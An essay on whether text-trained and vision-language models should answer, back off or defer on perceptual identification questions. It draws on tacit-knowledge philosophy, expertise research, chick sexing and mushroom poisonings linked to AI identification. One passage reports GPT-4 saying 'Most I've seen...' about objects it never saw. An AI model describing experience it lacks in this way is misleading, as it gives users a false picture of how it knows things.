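# Should text-trained models defer where expertise is perceptual and hard to put into words?

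## Tacit perceptual skill, text-trained models and what deferring means

Perceptual expertise is the trained ability to tell similar things apart by sight, sound, smell or touch. Birdwatchers, radiologists and people who gather wild mushrooms all have it. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which a person uses reliably but cannot fully state. Language models learn mostly from written text, but users bring them questions that an expert would settle by looking. Whether a model should answer such a question or send the user elsewhere depends on what the expert's skill consists of, how much of it has been written down, and what information the model has about the case.

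A forager finds a mushroom under some oaks and asks a chatbot whether it is edible. The forager first describes it as having a white cap, white gills and a stem about as long as a finger, then sends one photograph taken from above. A good mycologist (a specialist in fungi) with the whole mushroom in hand could probably give the right answer, but the chatbot has only the description and the photograph.

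Some people ask AI tools whether wild mushrooms are safe and eat them based on the answer. In July 2026, a family of three in the Chinese province of Guizhou fell ill after eating wild mushrooms that an AI tool had labelled non-toxic, according to 张 and 胡 (2026) in *极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高*, a report for the state broadcaster CCTV. In France, Landais (2026), in *700 intoxications aux champignons depuis septembre*, warned listeners in late October not to ask ChatGPT whether mushrooms are edible. By then, the health agency ANSES had counted 700 mushroom poisonings since September. Yang (2026), in *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning*, reported that French poison specialists suspect AI identification is behind a jump in cases. This is still only a suspicion, and the ANSES count includes mushroom poisonings of every origin, so it doesn't show how many began with a chatbot.

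### Knowing how, and being unable to say how

Ryle (1945) argues in *Knowing How and Knowing That* that "knowing how" does not reduce to "knowing that". He rejects the view, which many people still hold, that doing something cleverly means first consulting a truth and then acting on it. He imagines a strong chess player who tells a weak opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them, but still plays badly because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. A further maxim about when to use the others would not help, since he would have to apply that one too, and so on without end. Ryle concludes that people acquire a skill through exercises that someone corrects, not by accumulating facts.

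The mushroom-picking equivalent of the weak chess player is a person who has memorized a field guide but never picked a mushroom. Comparing a language model to this person is partly fair, but Ryle's argument shows only that recitation is poor evidence of skill. A model trained on an enormous amount of text may also have learned how to apply what the text states, and the way to find out is to watch it perform. Ryle also says that one can always, in principle, state why a skilled person tends to succeed. But the statement comes after the skill and mainly helps people who are still learning.

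Philosophers still disagree about whether knowing how is a separate kind of knowledge. Snowdon, in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, raised doubts about the division, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* warns that much of the recent debate misreads Ryle. The answer matters little to the forager, because even if the mycologist's skill is a body of facts, the mycologist might be unable to state them, and then they would not be in any book.

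That inability interested Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who gave tacit knowledge its name. In *The Tacit Dimension*, Polanyi starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His standard example is that we can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) explains this by a division within attention. When we recognise a whole, we rely on many clues while attending to what they add up to. He calls our awareness of the clues subsidiary and our awareness of the whole focal. If we turn to inspect the clues, we tend to lose the whole, as a pianist who concentrates on his fingers can paralyse himself. In an earlier essay, Polanyi had concluded that people can name what they attend to but are unsure or ignorant of what they merely rely on.

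The experimental support Polanyi cites is modest. The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared, yet they could not say which syllables they were. The psychologist Eriksen disputed the result for years but accepted it in 1960. So people can learn a cue without being able to report it, at least when the cue is a syllable paired with a shock. Polanyi's other examples are closer to the forager's problem. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can see true shapes in an X-ray of a lung, and university students learn to identify rocks, plants and animals by handling specimens in practical classes. He held that words cannot convey what such classes teach, and that it is not "even conveyed by pictures". The claim about pictures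 now looks doubtful, because programs trained only on labelled photographs can name many species correctly, so some of the skill can evidently be learned from pictures.

### Unwritten or unwritable

The phrase "cannot tell" in Polanyi's slogan is ambiguous. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* asks whether it means that a person cannot tell everything at one particular time, or can never tell it. The difference matters for text-trained models because somebody may later write down what nobody has written yet, and future models can then learn it, but more text will not help with knowledge that nobody can write down.

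In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what stops people from stating it. People could describe "relational" knowledge if somebody took the trouble. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* adds that it stays unsaid for quite shallow reasons, such as secrecy or an expert not realising that the listener needs telling. "Somatic" knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but cannot explain, such as balancing on a bicycle. People acquire "collective" knowledge only by living among others who have it. Collins thinks that relational and somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit, but that collective knowledge cannot, as far as anyone can now foresee.

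Collins's own fieldwork is the best example of the relational kind. In the 1970s he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser, which already worked in American laboratories. No scientist succeeded from written sources alone; everyone who succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who already knew how. The length of a particular electrical lead turned out to matter, but scientists had copied short leads from working machines without knowing why short ones worked. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* reasonably objects that if no one knew the lead mattered, no one had this knowledge, even tacitly. Either way, the written instructions did not mention the lead's length, and one sentence was enough to add it once somebody noticed.

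Mushroom picking involves all of these. An experienced picker digs up the base of the stem instead of cutting it, and may never think to tell a beginner this, though it could be written in any guidebook. Knowing the feel of the flesh, the smell and the overall look is closer to the somatic kind. Deciding how sure a person ought to be before eating is a social judgement. Collins similarly argues that machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of what counts as an acceptable loaf. He also insists that the kinds usually occur together, so it would be a mistake to classify a whole craft as just one of them.

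The bicycle shows why we should ask about the task separately from the person. Polanyi's formula for staying upright is that a rider at speed v with an angle of imbalance α should steer into a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/α. Nobody can ride by following it, but Collins remarks that a robot with faster reactions might, and he takes this to show that cycling is less tacit than it seemed. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* replies that the existence of such a robot would not change what a human rider knows, and that Collins has switched from the rider's knowledge to the task. The reply seems right as philosophy, but anyone deciding what to let a model do needs to consider both. What mycologists can explain limits what a model could have read. Whether a machine could do the task at all depends on whether some other procedure works, and a machine that learns from thousands of photographs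 may not need the mycologist's explanation.

An expert's failure to explain a skill is weak evidence that it can't be put into words. In *The art of chicken sexing*, a paper on people who tell male from female chicks at a glance, Horsey argues that recognition that feels like seeing a whole still depends on separate cues, which experts can't identify by introspection. When Britain needed aircraft spotters in 1940, the existing experts didn't know how they had acquired their skill or how to teach it, and trainers had to work by trial and error. Soldiers now learn specific cues for each aircraft. Horsey's main evidence that the cues are separate comes from experiments on reading, so applying it to aircraft or mushrooms is an inference, though a fair one.

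Some knowledge stays out of the written record simply because experts pass it on by talking. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) report that Collins sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard detectors. A physics professor had written it, and one of the physicists called it professionally done, but they recognised it as fringe work and set it aside, partly because of its style and because they had never heard of the journal. Physicists learn to make such judgements through conversation within a closed group, which language models have no access to. This example comes from the frontier of research, where little has yet been published. People have written a great deal about deadly mushrooms, so a text-trained model is less likely to lack facts about them than the experience of seeing them.

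### What "text-trained" covers now

A text-only model receives words but no images or sound. The forager who types "white gills" is a beginner and has already done the looking. The model can reason about the description, perhaps very well, but it cannot detect that the gills are really pale pink or that the forager has left out the ring on the stem.

Most chatbots now also accept photographs, which makes them vision-language models, meaning language models joined to an image encoder. In the usual design, software cuts the photo into small squares, and the encoder, a neural network often trained on pictures paired with captions, turns the squares into lists of numbers. A connecting layer converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words, and the model then processes the picture and question as one sequence to produce its reply. Some developers train on pictures and text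 together from the start, but the language part still typically learns mostly from text. The language model cannot recover any detail the encoder drops. Because it has been trained on so much writing about mushrooms, it can produce a fluent and plausible reply with very little help from the picture.

Developers train a specialist classifier on labelled images or recordings for one identification task, and it typically returns names from a fixed list, each with a score. 张 and 胡 explain that mushroom identification software compares an uploaded photo with labelled ones, settles on a species, and then looks up whether that species is poisonous. The software measures resemblance and does not test for the toxin, so if it picks the wrong species, the safety information it gives is for a different mushroom. Such a classifier is not text-trained, but it is one of the tools a text-trained model might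 hand the question to.

### Why the answer may be wrong

Suppose the chatbot looks at the forager's photo and calls a deadly mushroom edible. The model may never have learned in training to tell this species from its look-alike. In that case, a better model or a person could identify the mushroom correctly from the same photo.

The photo may also not contain the answer, in which case it is an unanswerable input and an expert could not identify the mushroom from it either. Wang Shouxian, who heads a Chinese research station for edible fungi, gave CCTV an example. The deadly amanita has a ring around its stem and a cup at its foot. A white edible mushroom that resembles it, the *jizong*, has no ring, and a long root-like base runs down from it into an insect nest. A picture taken from above can miss all of these features. Wang also mentioned a poisonous mushroom that looks like the oyster mushroom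 but glows in the dark, which an ordinary daylight photo will not record. His point is stronger than the one the computer scientist Xu Peng made in the same report, that AI works by probability and never reaches 100 per cent, because mycologists never reach it either. When the photo does not show the ring or base, a more capable model will not help, and the remedy is another photo or, better, the mushroom itself, dug up whole.

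A model can also have both the skill and the evidence but fail to use the evidence, and sending more photos will not fix this. For example, the ring may be plain in the picture, but the forager has written "I think this is a field mushroom", and the model's reply follows that hint or gives the answer most common in texts about white mushrooms.

All of these failures can produce the same confident sentence, so readers cannot tell from the reply which one has occurred. Finding out requires a separate test for each.

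### Abstaining, backing off and deferring

When a model should not answer a question as asked, it has several alternatives, which people often group together as "refusing". One is abstaining, which means giving no answer. For example, a chatbot asked whether a mushroom is edible replies only that it cannot tell. This is honest, but it doesn't tell the forager how to find out.

Backing off means giving a broader answer that is more likely to be right. The chatbot might say that the photo is consistent with an amanita, a genus that includes some of the most poisonous mushrooms known. A genus may be enough for a birdwatcher, but the forager asked whether the mushroom was edible. Some amanitas are, so the broader answer doesn't settle the question, although it is a good reason to leave the mushroom alone.

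Deferring means telling the user that a named kind of person, tool or test should decide instead. In the mushroom case, the chatbot would say that a mycologist or a local mushroom society needs to examine the whole specimen, including the base, and that the forager should not eat any of it before then. "Consult an expert" hardly qualifies, since the forager still has to work out which expert to ask and what to bring. A single reply can both back off and defer, and for the mushroom it probably should. Asking for a second photo of the stem and base is a separate response that tries to get the missing evidence, and it makes sense only if the model could use that evidence.

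Anyone setting a model's policy does best to take the questions in order, because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary. The first questions are whether the experts' skill is real and whether someone could write down the cues they use. If the experts do no better than guessing, there is nobody to defer to. The next questions are what a model can learn about appearances from text alone and, for models that accept pictures, whether the answer changes when the picture does. Birds, medical images and wild food are good test cases because they differ in how much labelled material exists and how much harm a mistake can do. The policy setter can use the results to choose between an answer, a broader answer and a referral, and then decide how to word it so that the user, such as a forager, acts on it.

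## Deciding whether a skill is real and whether it can be written down

Neither long experience nor confidence guarantees skill. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein describe how Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training as a psychologist in the Israeli army in the 1950s. After each assessment, he felt sure he could predict how well the candidate would do. Figures from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Anyone who wants a model to defer to experts therefore needs better evidence of skill than the experts' own confidence.

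### When experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman is known for documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied people, such as fire commanders, who judge well under pressure. They expected to disagree about intuition but mostly agreed. Both accept Herbert Simon's view that intuition is just recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back information stored in memory. By one estimate, chess masters can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces this way.

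If that is right, intuition is skilled only when the situation contains cues that reliably indicate the answer and the person has had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. The expert need not be able to name the cues, but somebody must in principle be able to specify them.

A burning building very probably gives some sign before it collapses, so a fire commander can learn to sense the danger. But experience can't teach a trader to predict next month's share price, because if public information could predict it, other traders would already have acted on it and the price would have moved. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He tested each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed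 hands, which gave the patients the disease.

The psychologist James Shanteau had already sorted occupations by how well their experts perform, and Kahneman and Klein report his results:

| Record | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Experts did well | Livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, insurance analysts |
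| Experts did badly | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Well at some tasks, badly at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) used the pattern to explain why two groups of researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied people who work on things that don't change. Experts also did better with predictable outcomes, plenty of experience and good feedback. This is encouraging for identification, since grading grain or judging soil is much the same kind of work as identifying mushrooms.

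The table describes whole occupations, but a model gets asked particular questions. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are like the nurses and auditors, skilled at some parts of their job and not at others, and that neither the professionals nor the people watching them can easily find the boundary. Auditors may be good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices and much worse at sensing fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A mycologist who can reliably name a species from a whole specimen might have no special ability to name it from a blurred photo, because that is a different task, and perhaps nobody has ever checked how well the mycologist does it.

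When experts have little skill, a formula may still have some. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professionals' judgements with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Kahneman and Klein attribute much of this to consistency. A formula applies weak cues the same way every time, while a person given the same case twice often reaches different conclusions. So for a question like whether a borrower will default, it may be right to defer to a statistical tool rather than a loan officer.

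### Wine judges

Wine judging looks like a perceptual skill. The wine stays the same while it is judged, and judges get a lot of practice, but it is hard to see how they could get good feedback. *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts* distinguishes objective feedback, such as losing a chess match, from subjective feedback, which comes from other people. A judge who gives gold to a mediocre wine can learn that other judges disagreed, but there is no further fact about which medal the wine deserved.

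Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested whether judges scored the same wine consistently. From 2005 to 2008, each panel of four expert judges received a flight of 30 wines that included three samples poured from the same bottle. Between 65 and 70 judges took this test each year. Only about 10 per cent kept their scores for the identical samples within a single medal group. Another 10 per cent sometimes scored the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked.

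The first of those figures may make the judges look worse than they are, because a wine near the border between silver and gold can change medal when its score moves by a point. That does not explain the judges who went from bronze to gold. Hodgson (2009), in *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, therefore proposed a standard based on Cohen's weighted kappa, which counts big disagreements for more than small ones. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so it is 1 for a judge who repeats every score exactly and 0 for one whose scores match no better than chance. Hodgson suggested that an expert should reach 0.7, but fewer than 30 per cent of the judges in two studies did. The threshold is a matter of choice, but 0.7 is not harsh for people whose scores decide medals.

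Hodgson's test concerns medals, so it doesn't show whether the same people can detect a spoiled wine or name a grape. It also measures only repeatability. A judge who awarded silver to every wine would be perfectly repeatable but useless, as would a mushroom expert who always made the same mistake. The test's great advantage is that nobody needs to know the right answer to run it. It takes almost no effort to show an expert the same photograph twice, a week apart and among many others. If the answers differ much, there is no point in asking whether the skill can be put into words.

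### Eighteen pictures of day-old chicks

Sexing day-old chicks easily meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Egg producers want to remove male chicks before spending money on feed, but the obvious differences, such as the rooster's comb, take a month to appear. In the late 1920s, Japanese researchers found that a bump inside the vent, about the size of a pinhead, differs between the sexes. Sexers call it the bead. Anyone can check a chick's sex by cutting it open and looking at its sex organs, as sexers did when they disagreed. Trainees practised on live birds while experts checked their work.

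Sexing also has a reputation as a skill that nobody can explain. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) opens with a published figure showing 18 chicks' genitals, with males in the left column and females in the right. Biederman tried occasionally over almost two decades to work out the difference between the columns, but failed. Most of the perceptual and cognitive psychologists he asked had also tried and failed.

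In 1984, a newspaper article led the researchers to Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. They watched him work and asked him to circle the part of each picture that mattered. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that the bead was convex in males and flat or concave in females. They showed Carlson drawings of the shapes, and he agreed that this was the difference. Some other sexers had been describing males as "round" and females as "pointy". The rule therefore combined Carlson's knowledge of where to look with the researchers' more precise description of the contrast.

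To test the rule, Biederman and Shiffrar recruited 36 students and faculty members who knew nothing about chicks. They showed them the 18 pictures in jumbled order, told them half were male, and asked them to judge by intuition. The participants got no feedback on their answers. Half of them, at the University of California at Santa Cruz, then spent about a minute reading a one-page instruction sheet. They were to find two large side lobes near the bottom of the picture, then look at the swelling between or just above the ends of the lobes. A male's swelling looks round and full, like a ball or a watermelon, while a female's looks flattish, or pointed like an upside-down pine tree. The sheet included sketches of two examples of each. The other half, at the State University of New York at Buffalo, got no instructions. Both groups then judged the same pictures again in a different order. Five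 professional sexers, who averaged 24 years in the job, also judged them.

| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professional sexers | 72% | – |

The novices started a little above the 50 per cent that guessing would give, probably because many of them assumed that a prominent bead meant a male, which is partly right. Those given the sheet read it for a minute and then outscored people who had done the job for decades. The group without the sheet got slightly worse, so seeing the pictures twice doesn't explain the gain. The researchers divided the groups by university, not at random, but the two groups' starting scores were so close that this probably matters little.

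The mistakes are more informative than the scores. Biederman and Shiffrar calculated what share of each group classified each picture correctly, then correlated the novices' figures with the professionals'. The correlation was .21 before the instructions and .82 afterwards. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in one group's figures that the other's can predict, which rose from about 4 per cent to 67 per cent. The taught novices now had trouble with the same pictures as the professionals. They matched the professionals better than one random part of the professional group matched the rest (.57), although that last figure is shaky because there were only five professionals.

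This is good evidence that both groups were using the same cue. If the novices had improved by using a different cue, they would probably have made different mistakes. One picture shows how the cue could mislead everyone. An unusual female had a concave bead that looked convex because it pointed towards the camera, and all five professionals called her a male.

### What a minute of reading leaves out

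The pictures make the professionals look less skilled than they are, so the test doesn't show that chick sexing takes a minute to learn. A poultry scientist had published them to illustrate rare and difficult types, and the professionals had never trained on pictures. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted each picture by how common its type is in commercial flocks, the professionals' expected accuracy rose from 72 to 84.1 per cent, and the taught novices' rose to 89.8 per cent.

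On live chicks, professionals get over 98 per cent right. The five in the study estimated their own best at about 99.4 per cent, at roughly 960 birds an hour, but hatcheries kept careful records because they paid per correct bird. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that the remaining gap comes from the photographs. A sexer unsure about a live chick can press on the vent and watch the bead change shape, which makes the contour easier to judge. The novices never had to learn to hold a live chick, clear its vent and expose the bead without hurting it, and the researchers doubted that the novices could have matched the professionals on the job.

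The last few per cent of accuracy take long practice and can be worth a great deal. The sexers said they reached 95 per cent accuracy in about two and a half months but needed two to six years, at about a million chicks a year, to reach their best. At one hatchery in the 1960s, a sexer earned one cent for each correct bird and paid 35 cents for each error, and so had to be right more than 97 per cent of the time to earn anything. At 95 per cent accuracy, a sexer would lose 80 cents on every hundred chicks, and the novices with their instruction sheet would lose far more. Whether written instructions are enough therefore depends on how costly mistakes are as well as on how much the instructions improve accuracy.

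The sheet also contained drawings, and no group received only the words, so the experiment cannot show how much a novice would gain from reading about watermelons and pine trees without the drawings. This matters a good deal for a text-only model. The participants could also already see whether a shape is round, an ability no sheet could supply. The instructions worked by telling them where to apply it.

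A text-only model that has learned the rule cannot sex a chick, but it can ask a user to find the bead and say whether it bulges. An untrained person may be able to answer that by looking. A vision-language model might be able to apply the rule itself, but only if it can make out the contour of a pinhead-sized bead in the user's photo.

### Which cues go into words

Biederman and Shiffrar explain that the bead works well as a written cue because a convex edge looks convex from almost any angle, just as a straight edge looks straight. They contrast such properties with "metric" ones, such as length or degree of curvature, which change with the viewpoint and are judged slowly and inaccurately. Their second example is a military training figure showing seven tanks. The tanks whose turrets have a completely rounded rear belonged to the Warsaw Pact, and the others belonged to NATO. A person who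 has read that sentence can sort all seven correctly.

A cue can probably be written down well if it is either-or rather than a matter of degree, if the writer can say where to find it, and if it holds from different viewing angles. A ring on a mushroom's stem meets these conditions better than a cap that is a slightly warmer brown than usual. Some rules are easy to write but hard for people to use. Biederman and Shiffrar note that people struggle to learn a category defined by a combination of independent features, such as six wheels on the ground together with a curved hatch cover. A program might not have this difficulty, so human novices' success with a written rule is an imperfect guide to how well a machine could use it.

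As with chick sexing, outsiders were able to get cues from neonatal intensive care nurses who could not at first state them. The nurses could sometimes tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. Kahneman and Klein describe how researchers used structured interviews to take the nurses through particular past cases, instead of asking them for their general method. Some of the cues they collected had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training programme. The programme spread widely, although Kahneman and Klein give no figures for how much it improved accuracy.

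Before the nurses were interviewed, a model trained on every nursing journal would have lacked some of their cues. For a few of those cues, it might have done worse than a model with no information, because the literature on adults supported the opposite conclusion.

### Is there anything special about knowing at a glance?

Horsey thinks people make too much of the mystery of chick sexing. He quotes a sexer's colleague who said of one chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel". Most people can't say how they recognise a chair or a tiger either, and they do that just as quickly and reliably. On his account, experts have trained this ordinary ability on unusual objects. The same could be true of radiologists who form a rapid impression of a scan and birders who recognise a bird by its overall look.

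Horsey uses attention to explain why people learn to recognize tigers without trying, while Biederman could stare at chicks for years without learning to sex them. People can pick up regularities without noticing, but the experiments he cites suggest that this happens only when they attend to the features that carry the information. Evolution may have equipped people to attend to the right parts of faces and animals, but it hasn't equipped them to look at a pinhead-sized bump in a chick's vent, so somebody has to point it out. They then check for it deliberately until, with practice, they need only a glance.

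This fits the experiment well, since one instruction about where to look did what years of unguided looking had not. It also suggests asking an expert who says "I just see it" where they are looking. In the reading experiments behind Horsey's claim about separate cues, people had to say whether a word named a flower and often said yes to "rows", so they must have been turning the letters into sounds. These experiments are less helpful here because letters have names and a fixed order, which is unusual for cues. A mushroom's smell may also consist of separate cues, yet there might be no words that would let a stranger recognise it.

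The sexers said that they looked at the bead, but also that they matched "types", which the bead rule leaves out. One sexer counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard that there were over a thousand. Biederman and Shiffrar think that these memories of past birds help in rare cases, where the bead's shape is hard to make out. A feature that reveals the sex in one type may be uninformative in another, so a sexer must recognise the type before knowing what to check. The colleague who saw "nothing there" may have remembered a chick that looked the same.

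Memory for past cases can also be quicker than a rule. Someone who knows the Leopard, a NATO tank, may recognise it by its rear grill without checking the turret. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of rare chicks, with the important features marked, would have saved trainees years of waiting for such birds to appear. They did not test this, but it is plausible, and the album would combine the benefits of the instruction sheet and of experience. Written knowledge is likely to fall short first on the exceptions, since a rule for the common cases fits in a sentence but each exception may need its own picture.

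A text-trained model may well have read the rule for typical specimens without having seen any cases. It is most likely to need labelled pictures, or someone else's judgment, for the odd specimens, on which experts spend most of their training. Nothing marks a rare type as rare, so the model may apply the common rule to it with full confidence.

### When describing gets in the way

The chick experiment suggests that words can greatly help perception, but there is also evidence that they can harm it. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. Some then wrote a description of the robber, while others listed American states and their capitals. Those who had described the robber were 25 per cent worse at picking him out of a line-up. Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing.

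The result became famous, but later researchers had trouble repeating it. A 2001 meta-analysis, summarised in *Why do words hurt*, found a small but statistically significant effect. A large group of laboratories then repeated the experiment under an agreed plan, with the results reported in *Registered Replication Report* (Alogna, Attaya and colleagues, 2014). People who described the robber straight after the video and saw the line-up about 20 minutes later were only 4 per cent less likely to pick him out. Those who waited 20 minutes before describing him and saw the line-up directly afterwards were 16 per cent less likely to do so.

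There are two figures because the first round mistakenly used different timing from Schooler's own first experiment. Schooler (2014), in *Turning the Lens*, admits that he had checked the plan without noticing the difference. The organisers added a second round with the original timing before anyone had analysed the results. Schooler reads the outcome as a clear vindication. The effect does seem to be real, but it is smaller than he first reported and sensitive to details that even he overlooked. In the original experiments, describing the robber made people more likely to choose an innocent man and more likely to say that the robber was absent, but in the replications only the second error increased.

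One explanation for verbal overshadowing is that describing something impairs memory for it when people can perceive it better than they can describe it. Fallshore and Schooler (1995), in *Verbal vulnerability of perceptual expertise*, found that describing a face made White participants worse at recognising White faces, with which they presumably had most practice, but not African American ones. Melcher and Schooler, in *Perceptual and conceptual training mediate the verbal overshadowing effect*, examined the same idea by training people in an unfamiliar domain. According to *When do words hurt?*, researchers have found overshadowing with maps and colours as well as faces, but the demands of the final memory test can weaken or even reverse it.

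This is consistent with Biederman and Shiffrar. Their novices read a description of a useful cue and could see the picture while they used it. The witnesses had to describe a face from memory, without being told which features mattered. Good instructions help people look, even though a bad description can interfere with their memory of what they saw.

The difference affects how a chatbot should question a user. Suppose a forager has left a mushroom in the wood, types a description of it from memory, and then chooses between several photographs the chatbot offers. This is fairly close to the setup in which the witnesses did worst. No one seems to have tested it with chatbots, and the harm would probably be modest. Still, it is safer to have the forager go back and answer specific questions with the mushroom in hand than to ask for a free description and treat it as data.

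### A checklist

Someone deciding whether a model should take on an identification task can put five questions to the human skill first.

1. How accurate are the experts when something other than their own opinion settles the answer? A dissection, a DNA test or a patient's later history will do. The test cases should be as common or as rare as they are in real use, or the results need weighting, and the experts should have the evidence that the model's users would send. If they are good with the specimen and poor with the photo, the model should ask for the specimen to go to an expert.

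2. Do experts agree with one another, and with themselves when they see the same case again? Low agreement means that a referral will get the user one person's opinion. High agreement is reassuring only if the first question has a good answer too, since people who trained together can share a mistake.

3. How do experts find out that they were wrong? Quick, clear feedback from the world makes it likely that their skill is real. If errors come to light years later or never, their confidence deserves little weight, and a statistical tool may be a better place to send the user.

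4. How much do novices improve after reading instructions? It is best to test them before and afterwards, with new pictures the second time and with a second group that reads nothing. One version of the instructions should contain only words, because drawings may be doing some of the work. A large gain from words alone means that a text-trained model could have learned the rule, and could at least guide a user who is looking at the object. It does not mean that the model can see the cue.

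5. How much more do they improve after studying labelled examples? If examples add a lot, particularly on rare cases, then reading has not captured the whole skill. A specialist classifier or an experienced person is then the better judge of those cases, and a text-trained model that answers the common ones needs some way of noticing that it has met an exception.

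## What a model learns about appearances from text

The novices who learned to sex chicks from a page of instructions could already tell a round shape from a flat one by sight. A text-only model has no visual input, so what it has learned about roundness comes from sentences in which people used the word. It may still have learned a lot, because there are a great many such sentences. The closest human comparison is people blind from birth, who also learn about colours and faraway animals largely from what other people say.

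### What blind people know about animals

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 adults who were blind from birth and two groups of sighted adults. Participants sorted cards with the names of 30 common animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, skin texture or colour. The correlation between the blind and sighted groups' piles (1 is complete agreement) was .81 for shape and .77 for texture but only .35 for colour. These group averages overstate how closely individuals agreed. A typical blind participant's colour piles correlated with the sighted group's at .12, compared with .53 for a typical sighted participant.

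This is odd if blind people learn by remembering descriptions, because colour is the easiest of these to describe. Sighted participants labelled their colour piles in a word or two and mostly chose the same words, while their labels for the shape piles were long and varied from person to person. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers, but not its colour. Colour is less closely tied to kind, and animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

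The mistakes fit this explanation. Thirty per cent of the blind participants said elephants have fur and 50 per cent said hippos do, a sensible guess about a mammal. Asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich differed most in shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference was occasionally more accurate than sight. Most blind participants said sharks have scales, as fish generally do, while most sighted participants said they have skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

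The result on colour has other explanations. The philosopher John Locke thought that a blind person who had felt shapes before could learn a statue's shape from a description, but would have no experience to attach to the word for its colour. Kim and colleagues can't fully rule this out. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) replied in *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition* that the way sighted people talk does not help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. If so, a model trained on ordinary talk might have the same gap. But models also train on encyclopedias and field guides, which state colours outright, and on far more of them than anyone has heard read aloud.

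Inferring how something looks from what kind of thing it is works worst for the distinctions needed to identify it. Blind and sighted participants agreed about how birds differ from land mammals but disagreed about how the mammals differ from one another. In *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, blind and sighted people judged how similar pairs such as a crow and a dove are, and they agreed least about birds. A model that has read little about a rare species may likewise infer its appearance from its genus, which will usually be right but will be wrong for a species that looks unlike its relatives.

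*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) compared blind people directly with a model. The researchers asked 19 blind people, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, to guess how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects has, including a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. Sighted people's guesses correlated at .72 with the average of a separate sighted group, and blind people's at .59. GPT-4's guesses correlated at .50 with blind people's and also with sighted people's, which is quite good for a quantity that people rarely write down. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its number for manuals, its answer began "Most I've seen usually have a base color", although it had never seen a manual. People write such phrases when they have looked at something, so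 a user could easily think the model had looked too.

### Judging colours from codes and smells from names

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar pairs of colours, sounds and tastes are. They gave the models text instead of the colours or sounds themselves. For colours they used hex codes, which state how much red, green and blue a colour contains (#FF0000 is pure red). Each prompt included three examples of human ratings, and they averaged ten answers for every pair.

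The best model's ratings correlated with people's at .92 for pitch, .89 for loudness and .89 for colour. They also reproduced the colour wheel and people's tendency to hear notes an octave apart as alike. The correlations were lower for spoken consonants (.57), taste (.54) and timbre, the quality that makes an oboe sound different from a flute (.42). The figure for consonants is better than it looks, because the ratings from two halves of the human participants correlated at only .46.

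A hex code fully specifies a colour, and a frequency nearly does the same for a pitch. A person or an instrument has already done the sensing, so the model only has to work out how people compare the results. "Quinine" and "oboe" are just names, and there is no such code for how a mushroom looks, so in these cases the model has to rely on what people have written. This difference in input probably explains much of the gap between the scores for colour and those for taste.

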